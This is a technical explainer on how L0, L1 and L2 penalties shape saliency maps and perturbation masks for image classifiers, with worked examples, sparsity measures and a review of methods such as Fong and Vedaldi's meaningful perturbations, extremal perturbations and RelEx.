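# Sparsity penalties on saliency maps: how the L0, L1 and L2 norms shape an explanation and what each gives up

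## What a norm penalty does to a saliency map

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part mattered to a model's output. In image classification the parts are usually pixels, so the map is a picture, bright where pixels mattered a lot and dark where they didn't. Researchers use these maps to find out, for instance, whether a network recognizes a cow by the animal or by the grass around it.

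Many saliency maps are hard to read because almost every pixel receives some score. A common remedy is to penalize a norm of the scores, which is a number that measures their overall size. The method adds this norm, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity it already minimizes. The look of the map then depends on how the norm penalizes the scores. L0 and L1 penalties can set small scores to zero, while an L2 penalty in its usual squared form shrinks every score but removes none.

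### Gradients and masks

The quickest way to get a saliency map is to take a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$. There the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

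$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

These derivatives are the input gradient. A colour image has three of them per pixel, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

A gradient map describes the effect of small changes to the image, which is not quite what most people want to know. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that a linear classifier has the same gradient $w$ for every image, so a photograph of a robin and one of an empty sky would produce identical maps. The problem is milder in a deep network, but they argued that it can explain why gradient maps are "rather diffuse", with strong responses in regions that contain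 nothing obviously relevant.

Their alternative is a mask, an array of values between 0 and 1 that says how much of each pixel to keep. Where the mask is 1 the pixel stays; where it is 0, blur, noise or a constant colour takes its place. In the version that they call the preservation game, an optimizer looks for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)),$$

where $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the masked image, $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The deletion game runs the other way: it looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and there the penalty falls on $1 - m$. In either case the optimized mask serves as the saliency map. It costs more than a gradient, since Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 optimization steps for each image.

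An input gradient can be computed without a penalty, but a mask needs one or a similar constraint. With $\lambda = 0$, a preservation mask could leave the entire image visible, which would keep the score high but explain nothing.

The main argument for focused saliency maps is that they should be easier for people to understand. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) suggested this about maps that highlight only a few elements of an image, in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, but left it to be tested in a user experiment. A focused map may still be unfaithful, meaning that its scores don't match what the model uses. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, measured both focus and faithfulness while pruning an image classifier, which involves deleting its smallest weights and retraining the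 rest. For plain input gradients, the maps were most focused with about 10% of the weights removed and most faithful at 20%. For integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline image, focus peaked near 20%, while faithfulness improved only past 30% and was best at 50 to 70%.

### The norms, and where exact zeros come from

Take a vector $x$ with entries $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For $p \geq 1$ its Lp norm is

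$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute values. With $p = 2$, it is the square root of the summed squares, which is the vector's ordinary length. As $p$ grows, it approaches the largest absolute value, the L-infinity norm. L0 is the number of non-zero entries, which Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, obtain as the limit of $\sum_i |x_i|^q$ as $q$ falls to zero. People call L0 a norm by custom, but it isn't one, because doubling a vector should double its norm and the number of non-zero entries doesn't change. Values of $p$ between 0 and 1 don't give norms either. With $p = 1/2$, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1 but their sum has size 4, and the norm of a sum can't exceed the sum of the norms, which here is 2. When using these quantities as penalties, authors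 generally drop the outer root and add up $|x_i|^p$, which for $p = 2$ gives the squared L2 norm.

To see which penalties produce zeros, consider one entry with raw score $y > 0$ and new score $x$, where $x$ is chosen to minimize $\frac{1}{2}(x - y)^2$ plus a penalty of weight $\lambda$. As $x$ rises from zero, the first term initially falls at the rate $y$. An L1 penalty rises at the constant rate $\lambda$, so if $y$ is no larger than $\lambda$, raising $x$ does not lower the total and $x$ stays at exactly zero. Half the squared L2 norm rises at the rate $\lambda x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, so any raw score above zero, however faint, stays above zero. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the penalty $|x|^p$ is infinitely steep at the origin, and the L0 penalty jumps by $\lambda$ as soon as $x$ leaves zero. In both cases a small enough step away from zero raises the total, so an entry becomes nonzero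 only if some value well away from zero gives a lower total.

The same argument has a geometrical version. In two dimensions, the vectors whose L1 norm stays within a given limit form a diamond with its corners on the axes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes minimizing a norm under linear constraints as inflating such a shape until it first touches the set of admissible solutions. The diamond tends to touch at a corner, where at least one coordinate is exactly zero. The corresponding L2 shape is a disk, which has no corners and so lacks this tendency to produce zeros.

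*Nonsmoothness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that all the penalties with $p$ from 0 to 1 induce zeros. Only $p = 1$ among them is convex, which means that the penalty itself creates no false minima where an optimizer could get stuck. Minimizing L0 subject to a set of linear equations, which means finding the solution with the fewest non-zero entries, is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known. L0 also gives an optimizer no slope to follow, because changing a non-zero entry slightly leaves the count the same. L1 is a popular substitute for L0 for these reasons.

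### Four scores and a penalty of weight 1

Suppose a saliency map has four pixels with raw scores (4, 2, 1, 0.5). We choose new scores that minimize half the squared distance to the raw scores plus a penalty of weight 1. In the table below, the Gini index and Hoyer sparsity measure how concentrated the new scores are. Both are 0 when all scores are equal.

| Penalty | New scores | Non-zero entries | L1 norm | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity |
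|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| L0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.658 |
| Lp sum with p = 1/2 | 3.74, 1.61, 0, 0 | 2 | 5.35 | 0.600 | 0.687 |
| L1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.735 |
| Half the squared L2 norm | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.383 | 0.373 |

The L1 row follows from soft thresholding, which subtracts the weight $\lambda$ from the size of each entry and stops at zero. The new score is $\mathrm{sign}(y)\max(|y| - \lambda, 0)$. So 4 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, and the other two become 0, including the third, whose size exactly equals $\lambda$.

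L0 leads to hard thresholding. Keeping an entry adds 1 to the objective, whatever its size, and dropping it adds half its square, which is 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.125 for the four entries. So L0 keeps only the first two, and it leaves their values unchanged because shrinking them would not lower the penalty. *$\ell_0$ Factor Analysis* (2024) gives the general rule, which sets entries below $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ (here 1.41) to zero and leaves the rest alone.

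Penalizing half the squared L2 norm divides every score by $1 + \lambda$, which is two here. The map looks the same once rescaled for display, and its Gini index stays at 0.383, yet this row has the smallest L1 norm in the table. A low L1 norm therefore doesn't indicate a focused map unless the overall scale is fixed.

L1 both shrinks and thresholds, and the shrinkage distorts the scores that survive. In the raw map the first pixel scores twice as much as the second; after the L1 penalty it scores three times as much. That is also why the L1 result has a higher Gini index than the L0 result, although both keep the same two pixels. Taking an equal amount from a large score and a small one makes them more unequal. Shen and Yu (2026), in *Exact Series and Error-Controlled Evaluation of the Nonconvex $\ell_p$ Proximity Operator*, list over-shrinking of large entries as the known drawback of L1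 and present $p$ between 0 and 1 as the middle way. For that range the threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{2-p}{2(1-p)}\,\big(2\lambda(1-p)\big)^{1/(2-p)},$$

which equals 1.5 for $p = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1$. At the threshold the new score jumps from 0 to 1, and from there on the shrinkage fades as the raw score grows: the entry of 2 loses 0.39 and the entry of 4 only 0.26. When $p$ approaches 0 the rule turns into hard thresholding, and when it approaches 1 it turns into soft thresholding, as *A unified analysis of convex and non-convex lp-ball projection problems* (2022) sets out.

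The L2 norm without the square multiplies all the entries by a common factor, about 0.78 in this example, giving roughly (3.13, 1.57, 0.78, 0.39). If the weight exceeded the length of the whole vector, here 4.61, it would set every entry to zero at once. This makes the penalty useless for picking out single pixels but useful for groups of them. Bach and colleagues describe penalties that add up the L2 norms of several groups so that all the entries in a group become zero together.

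The right weight depends on the scale of the scores. If the raw map is doubled to (8, 4, 2, 1) and the weight stays at 1, L1 gives (7, 3, 1, 0). Three pixels now stay nonzero instead of two, even though their relative scores in the raw map haven't changed. A weight that works for one model or image may therefore be much too weak or too strong for another.

### When the total is fixed

Now suppose the scores are non-negative and must add up to 1. Some attribution methods have a similar built-in constraint called the sum property, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline input. Compare the focused map (1, 0, 0, 0) with the uniform map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

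The L1 norm is 1 for both maps. When no scores are negative, the L1 norm equals their total, so if the total is fixed, an L1 penalty adds the same constant to every candidate and doesn't affect which one is chosen. The squared L2 norm is 1 for the focused map and 0.25 for the uniform one, so penalizing it favours the uniform map, the opposite of what most people want from a sparsity penalty. The L0 norm is 1 for the focused map and 4 for the uniform one, and the sum of square roots ($p = 1/2$) is 1 and 2 respectively, so penalizing either favours the focused map.

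The L2 norm can also lead to the focused map if a method rewards a large norm instead of penalizing it, while keeping the total of the scores fixed. Without the fixed total, the method could keep increasing the reward by making the scores larger.

L1 can also give different masks the same penalty. If every mask value is exactly 0 or 1, L0 and L1 both equal the number of pixels kept. But gradient-based optimization requires values in between, and then four pixels kept at quarter strength have the same L1 penalty as one pixel kept in full. The L1 term doesn't favor a crisp mask over a faint one with the same total, and the choice between them depends on the model's response.

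### Penalty or budget

A penalty adds a weighted norm to the objective, while a budget limits the norm's size. Bach and colleagues explain that for convex problems, under weak assumptions, every solution of the budget problem also solves the penalized problem for some weight, and vice versa. In the four-pixel example, an L1 weight of 1 corresponds to an L1 budget of 4. No general formula converts weights into budgets, because the match depends on the data. For L0, a range of weights matches one budget. In the same example, any L0 weight between 0.5 and 2 keeps exactly two of the four pixels.

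The equivalence can fail for neural networks because they are not convex. For example, a face detector that needs to see both eyes might give a class score of 0 with no pixels kept, 0.1 with the best single pixel, and 1 with the best pair. A budget of one pixel returns the best single pixel, but no penalty weight does, because the weight per pixel would have to be below 0.1 for one pixel to beat none and above 0.9 for one pixel to beat two.

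Researchers disagree about which form is more practical. Bach and colleagues found the penalized form easier to tune when fitting statistical models, because small changes in the weight usually affect performance less than small changes in the budget. For saliency masks, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) preferred the budget form in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Earlier mask objectives added a model response, an area and a smoothness term (usually total variation), which have no common unit. Different weights gave different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

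Their solution was to fix the mask's area. The optimizer searches for the smooth mask that maximizes the model's response while covering, say, 5% of the image, then 10%, 20% and so on. The explanation is the mask with the smallest area that brings the response up to a set level. Readers can understand a result such as "the model needs about a tenth of the image to reach its original score" more readily than a penalty weight of $10^{-4}$. In one example, about 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher class score than the whole photograph.

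To enforce the budget, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from smallest to largest and penalize the squared L2 distance between the sorted list and a target made of zeros followed by ones. This penalty also favors crisp masks over faint ones with the same total. With four pixels and a budget of one, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) matches it exactly once sorted, while the uniform mask (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has a penalty of 0.75. They make the penalty's weight as large as the numerics allow, so the choice of weight has little influence on the resulting mask.

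### Measuring how focused a map is

A saliency map is sparse when its scores are concentrated on a few entries and the rest are zero or small. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, uses the word in the same loose way, for solutions in which most entries are "zero or negligible". Counting zeros is a poor way to measure this, because real maps contain many tiny values and few exact zeros, and L0 counts a score of 0.000001 the same as a score of 1.

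Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, several of which they took from economists' work on unequal wealth. Moving some of a large entry to a smaller one should lower sparsity. Multiplying everything by a constant should not matter, and neither should joining a vector to an identical copy of itself. Adding the same amount to every entry should lower sparsity, while letting one entry grow without limit, or appending zeros, should raise it. Only the Gini index met all six. With the absolute values sorted from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(N)}$, it is

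$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}.$$

For the raw scores in the example, the sorted entries 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are multiplied by 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125 respectively. The products add up to 2.3125. Dividing this sum by the scores' total of 7.5, doubling the result and subtracting it from 1 gives an index of 0.383. The index is 0 for a uniform map and $1 - 1/N$ for an N-pixel map with a single non-zero entry, which is 0.75 for four pixels and very nearly 1 for fifty thousand.

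The other common measure comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, and compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

Hoyer sparsity is 1 for a single non-zero entry and 0 when all entries have the same size. At a fixed L1 norm it rises with the L2 norm, so rewarding it has the same effect as the reversed-sign L2 reward in the fixed-total example. It fails the copying criterion because (1, 0) scores 1 but (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.59, while the Gini index is 0.5 for both. Enlarging a map by repeating its pixels has the same effect as copying, so the Gini index is safer for comparing maps of different resolutions.

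Gomez and colleagues use a simpler measure. They shift and scale the map so that its scores run from 0 to 1, then divide the maximum by the mean. Because of the shift, a constant background doesn't affect the result. Adding 10 to each of the raw scores lowers the Gini index from 0.383 to 0.061 but leaves the ratio of maximum to mean at 2.55. The two measures will therefore differ on maps with a uniform background, and whether that background should count against a map is a matter of taste.

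Dividing a saliency map by ten divides its L1, L2 and L-infinity norms by ten, but does not change its Gini index, Hoyer sparsity or ratio of maximum to mean. L0 does not change either if it counts every nonzero entry. In practice, people often count only the entries above a small threshold, and that count depends on the map's scale.

### Insertion and deletion tests

None of these measures involves the model, so a map with one bright pixel in a random corner has a near-perfect Gini index. Many studies check a map against the model's behaviour using two tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018).

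The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the model's probability for the class in question against the fraction of pixels removed. The probability should drop quickly if the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the model relies on, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

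The insertion and deletion tests replace missing pixels differently. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion because adding pixels to a plain canvas can create sharp edges that act as false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a flat background may look like a balloon to a classifier. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

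Both tests use the order of the scores and ignore their sizes. In the four-pixel example, the raw map and the L2 result would therefore score the same. The L0 and L1 results would match them for the first two pixels, after which the order depends on how the software breaks the tie between zeros. Gomez and colleagues showed the same effect on a real map by sharpening it step by step without changing the ranking. Its appearance changed completely, but its insertion and deletion scores stayed the same. When they compared six ways of making maps for one bird classifier, the method with the best deletion score had a focus of 6.73 on their ratio, while the most focused method had 8.54. Focus does affect the scores indirectly where it changes the ranking, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion.

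### A fixed model or a model in training

A sparsity penalty can enter at two different moments. In the first case the model is finished, and the penalty shapes only the explanation:

$$\min_{m} \; -f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)) + \lambda\,\Omega(m),$$

where $\Omega$ is the chosen norm. The weights of the network stay as they are, and so does its accuracy. What can suffer is the account of the model: a strong penalty may drop pixels that the model does use.

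In the second case the penalty joins the training loss, and the optimizer adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the model itself:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\Omega(\phi(\theta, x_i)),$$

with $\phi(\theta, x_i)$ standing for the attributions of the model on example $x_i$. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) follows this plan with a reward for a high Gini index, computed on attributions for the dataset as a whole. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) seeks concentrated attributions with no explicit penalty on them, by training on inputs altered to raise the loss. If training of this kind succeeds, the focused map may be a perfectly fair description of a model that has come to rely on fewer pixels. The cost, if there is one, shows up in the model's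 predictions.

Training also makes the problem of scale harder, because input gradients have no fixed range, whereas mask values stay between 0 and 1. Dividing all of a network's class scores by two leaves every prediction unchanged, since the largest score is still the largest. It also halves the L1 norm of the scores' gradient without changing the gradient's Gini index. A lower L1 norm after training with an L1 penalty on gradients therefore doesn't by itself show that the maps are more focused.

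## An L1 penalty on the deleted area of an image

Most of the masks that Fong and Vedaldi published come from the deletion game, in which an optimizer removes part of a photograph until the network no longer recognizes the object, while an L1 penalty keeps the removed part small. With only the L1 penalty, the optimizer tended to find patterns that fooled the network. A smoothness penalty helped, but it was hard to balance with L1. In 2019 Fong and colleagues dropped both penalties and fixed the area of the mask in advance.

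### The objective, term by term

The full deletion objective is

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_{u}\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);\, m))\big],$$

with every mask value between 0 and 1.

The entries of $1-m$ give the share of each pixel that the mask deletes, so the L1 norm in the first term is the total amount deleted. This term is zero when the mask leaves the whole image visible.

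The second term is the total variation. $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between the mask value at position $u$ and the values next to it, one across and one down. The term raises the absolute differences to the power $\beta$ and sums them over the mask. It is zero for a uniform mask, and every edge increases it.

The third term is the class score of the masked image, averaged over random shifts $\tau$ of zero to three pixels between image and mask. A mask that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels does badly on this average.

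The preservation game, which penalizes $\|m\|_1$ and rewards a high score, gets the same total variation term and the same random shifts.

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, compared the deletion and preservation versions by eye and preferred deletion. A mask can always delete some evidence for a class, but when the class score is already low, a preservation mask may be unable to raise it without creating artifacts.

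Fong and Vedaldi blurred deleted pixels by default instead of replacing them with noise or a constant colour. Lower mask values gave stronger blur, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Blur looks more like something a camera might produce, while flat colour and noise create sharp contrasts that a network may react to.

The optimizer adjusts a grid of 28 by 28 values rather than each pixel of the mask. The method then enlarges the grid eightfold to the size of the image and smooths it. The network was GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection, and $f_c$ was its probability for the class. The default weights were $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$, with $\beta = 3$. Each run started from the smallest central disc that removed 99% of the score when blurred.

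The L1 weight is so small that deleting all 784 cells of the grid adds only 0.078 to the loss. Deleting them may lower the probability by close to 1. Ignoring smoothness, deleting a cell reduces the loss whenever it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.

### Why L1 needs a smoothness term

Suppose the objective had only the L1 term and the class score, with a separate mask value for each pixel. Let $s_u$ be the rate at which the score falls as pixel $u$ of the intact image starts to fade. Deleting a small amount $\delta$ of that pixel lowers the score by about $\delta s_u$ and adds $\lambda_1\delta$ to the penalty, so it reduces the objective wherever $s_u$ exceeds $\lambda_1$. This comparison doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels. Since the input gradients of ordinary networks are noisy, the pixels that pass the threshold are likely to be scattered across the image.

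The L1 norm does not push the deleted cells together. Nine fully deleted cells have an L1 norm of 9 whether they form a block or lie far apart. Their total variation is lower in a block, because a 3-by-3 block has 12 edges between deleted and intact cells, while nine isolated cells have 36.

An optimizer that can choose pixels one by one has much the same freedom as someone constructing an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Fong and Vedaldi found that optimizing their simple objective tended strongly to produce adversarial masks. One mask lowered the probability of "espresso" from 0.9964 to 0.0000 by adding swirls along the rim of the cup. Another lowered "maypole" from 0.9568 to 0.0000 by adding sharp shapes in the sky, without altering the pole.

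These two examples don't isolate the effect of L1, because both masks also had a total variation penalty. The maypole mask used the default weights for both terms but replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour. So the smoothness penalty was not enough by itself, and the blur, the coarse grid and the random shifts probably mattered too. Later work still pairs the two penalties. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a masking network together with a classifier and includes a smoothness loss to remove high-frequency noise from the masks.

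The exponent $\beta$ determines which kind of edge has the smallest penalty. A drop from 1 to 0 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty for any $\beta$. If the mask falls in four steps of 0.25, the penalty is still 1 for $\beta = 1$, but for $\beta = 3$ it is $4 \times 0.25^3$, or about 0.06. The default setting therefore favours soft edges, and the resulting masks look like blurred patches.

### What the 2017 masks found

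Anyone can test a deletion mask by editing the photograph. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring a box around the jar lowered the class probability from 0.610 to 0.351, while blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that the training photographs for this class contained more spoons than jars, and a look at some of them seemed to confirm this. For a pickup truck, blurring the part highlighted by a rival method raised the probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring the part under the mask lowered it to 0.018.

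To test whether the masks depended on fine detail, they smoothed the masks further, turned them into black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores fell quickly when the deleted area was blurred, and also when it was replaced with noise or a constant colour, which the optimizer had not used for these masks. This is good evidence that the masks were no longer just adversarial patterns.

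Another experiment measured how small the masked regions were. For each saliency method, it found the smallest box around the high-scoring pixels that, when blurred, removed a given share of the class score. The masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels, from 80% to 99%. The comparison favours the masks, though, because only they were optimized to lower this network's score by blurring.

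The masks could also be used to study many images at once. Across 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes, eyes mattered more than feet in every class. A low mask value means deletion, and the feet had a higher value than the eyes. The difference was large for tigers, at 3.82 times, and slight for bison, at 1.07 times.

Masks for adversarial examples looked abnormal. A classifier given only the masks could distinguish attacked images from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the mask to an attacked image restored the network's original prediction in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

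The masks did less well at locating whole objects. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the masks hit 37.49% of the time. Plain gradients scored 36.40%, and the best method, contrastive excitation backprop, which traces class evidence backwards through the network, scored 50.95%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the masks to come first, because a minimal deletion may cover only a dog's face, or fall outside the object entirely if the network relies on something else. But they also found that the masks failed on very small objects, and they blamed the L1 and total variation penalties.

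### Two penalties in competition

At the default weights, a hard-edged block of nine deleted cells incurs an L1 penalty of 0.0009 and a total-variation penalty of 0.12. Softening the edges greatly reduces the total-variation penalty, but it still strongly influences the shape of the mask. It affects small regions most because their boundaries are long relative to their areas, which is consistent with the failures on small objects.

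The balance also depends on the grid's resolution. On a grid with half as many cells per side, the same region covers a quarter as many cells, but its boundary is half as many cells long. Fong and Vedaldi encountered this when they masked internal layers of VGG-16, another image classifier. They raised the L1 weight from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for a layer of 112 by 112 positions to $10^{-2}$ for one of 7 by 7, and cut the total variation weight from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$. For the object location tests, they used ten times the default L1 weight and $\beta = 2$.

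In *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi compared the old masks with new ones for 60 photographs. Some of the old masks missed the object completely or had an unnatural speckled texture. When a photograph showed several objects of the same class, the old mask highlighted only one connected region. Fong and colleagues attributed the instability "most likely in part" to the trade-off between L1 and total variation. They compared the masks by eye, and the old masks explained GoogLeNet while the new ones explained VGG-16.

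The trade-off probably explains only part of the instability. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) left both penalty weights at their defaults and changed other settings of the 2017 method, using 1,735 photographs. Changing the number of optimization steps moved the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the random seed did, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much. With more blur, the masks became noisier and more scattered for an ordinary classifier, but smoother and more compact for an adversarially trained version of it. The masks for adversarially trained networks also settled within about 10 steps and varied less with the step count. The penalties were the same for both kinds of network, so part of the instability must come from the network.

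### Fixing the area instead

For a chosen area $a$, the 2019 method, called extremal perturbations, solves

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m}\; f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) - \lambda\,\|\mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{sort}(m)$ is the sorted list of mask values, and $r_a$ is the template of zeros followed by ones. The score $f_c$ is now the network's output before conversion to a probability.

This penalty measures the squared distance between the sorted mask values and a template of zeros and ones, so it produces a nearly binary mask. For a mask with values (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and a budget of two pixels, the sorted values are (0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9) and the template is (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives a penalty of 0.34. Lowering the penalty means pushing 0.9 and 0.6 up to 1, and 0.4 and 0.1 down to 0. An ordinary squared L2 penalty, which measures the distance to zero, would push all four values down, and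 the largest hardest. An L1 budget of 2 would change nothing, because the values already add up to 2.

Sorting only rearranges the values, so a gradient-based optimizer can still pass each entry's gradient back to the pixel it came from. The method sorts again after every step, so a pixel that has risen in the ranking may move from the part pulled towards 0 to the part pulled towards 1.

The method makes the mask smooth by building it from a coarse grid. Each grid value becomes a soft disc, and each pixel of the full mask takes roughly the largest value among the discs that cover it. Averaging the discs would lower the peaks, so a pixel meant to stay fully visible might end up at 0.7. The mask's edges are still somewhat soft, so they can't match the template exactly. Fong and colleagues consider this an advantage because a mask with a short boundary then fits the template better than one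 with a long boundary.

The optimizer runs for 1,600 steps from a fully visible image, with $\lambda$ starting at 300 and doubling twice along the way. The procedure repeats for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. With the intact photograph's score as the level to reach, the smallest sufficient area is

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x_0; m_a)) \geq f_c(x_0)\}.$$

Fong and colleagues wrote that this removed all tunable settings from the optimization. That is true of the trade-off between penalties, but users still have to choose the width of the discs, the strength of the blur and the list of areas.

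In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, the new masks scored 88.7% with VGG-16. Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, scored 86.6%. With ResNet-50, a deeper network, the new masks scored 86.3% and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%. A binary mask has no highest point, so the new masks' scores come from adding up masks of four different areas and blurring the sum.

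They also checked whether a larger mask always scores at least as high as a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. The test is lenient because it covers only areas below $a^*$. Only one of the areas listed above is smaller than 10%, so an image with an $a^*$ of 10% passes automatically.

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, pointed out that the method computes the mask for each area from scratch, so the 10% mask may select a different region from the 5% mask. They trained a small network that takes a pixel's position and the desired area as inputs and returns the mask value, which made the masks grow more continuously. Fixing the area still didn't make the explanation unique, because different starting weights for that network could lead to plausible masks that didn't overlap at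 all.

### A smaller L1 norm and nearby inputs

Another argument for L1 has to do with consistency. If two photographs are almost identical and the network treats them alike, their saliency maps should be alike too. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, argued that a smaller L1 norm helps with this, and built a method called RelEx on the idea. It makes 100 noisy copies $x_i$ of an image and looks for one mask that suits them all:

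$$\min_m\; -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i}\log f_c(m\odot x_i) + \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{100}\sum_{i}\log\big(1-f_c((1-m)\odot x_i)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so removed pixels become zero instead of being blurred. The first term encourages the kept part to support the class, and the last discourages the discarded part from supporting it. There is no total variation term.

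The theoretical case concerns the gradient of the loss $L(x,m) = -\log f_c(m\odot x)$ with respect to the image. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $\log f_c$ with respect to the masked image. Then $\nabla L(x,m) = -m\odot g(x)$, and for a nearby image $x_i$

$$\|\nabla L(x_i,m)-\nabla L(x_0,m)\|_2 \le \|m\|_2\,\|g(x_i)-g(x_0)\|_2 \le \|m\|_1\,\|g(x_i)-g(x_0)\|_2.$$

A smaller L1 norm lowers the upper bound on how much the gradient can change between neighbours. Other things being equal, it also increases the guaranteed distance an image can move before the masked version loses its class.

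This is weaker support for L1 than it seems. The proof first derives a bound with the L2 norm, then replaces that norm with the L1 norm, which is never smaller, so the L2 bound is tighter. The L-infinity norm gives an even tighter bound, because multiplying a vector by a mask scales its length by at most the largest mask value. For a binary mask that keeps 5,000 pixels, the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 5,000, about 71, and 1. The L-infinity bound is therefore the same for a mask that keeps 50 pixels as for one that keeps 5,000. Removing pixels removes terms from the difference but changes $g$ too, since $g$ depends on what remains visible. The inequality also applies to a single fixed mask, whereas the claim is about the masks that an optimizer would find for two separate images.

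Lim and colleagues tested RelEx on images that an attacker had altered to mislead ResNet-50. Multiplying the attacked image by its RelEx mask restored the original class almost every time. On a combined measure of deletion and preservation, RelEx scored 0.94 under the weakest attack, compared with 0.05 for the 2017 mask. On unaltered photographs, RelEx had the best deletion score, 0.057, but its preservation score of 0.41 was below Grad-CAM's 0.56.

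RelEx did about as well as other methods when they measured consistency directly, by comparing the pixel rankings of maps for clean and attacked images. Without the noisy copies, it did worse than all the other methods under the main attack. Their ablations varied the copies and the length of the optimization, but not the L1 weight, so the experiments don't show that L1 made the masks more consistent.

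For 400 small images of a single class, RelEx also found masks that brought the network's score close to 1 for any of the ten classes in the dataset. Lim and colleagues took this as a sign that the method extracts whatever evidence an image contains. But the masks may instead be acting as adversarial patterns, since an image of one class seldom contains strong evidence for the other nine. A smoothness penalty should make such patterns harder to find.

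### Masks as baselines in 2025 and 2026

These scores are dated and most of the networks behind them are old, but the method is still in use. *SSplain* (2025), a method for explaining diagnoses from retinal images, combines a sparsity constraint on the mask with a total variation penalty. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) applies L1 and a variant of total variation to models that answer questions about pictures. It also adds a small L2 penalty that fades during optimization. This penalty makes the problem closer to convex at the start, which reduces the risk of oscillating or getting stuck in a poor solution.

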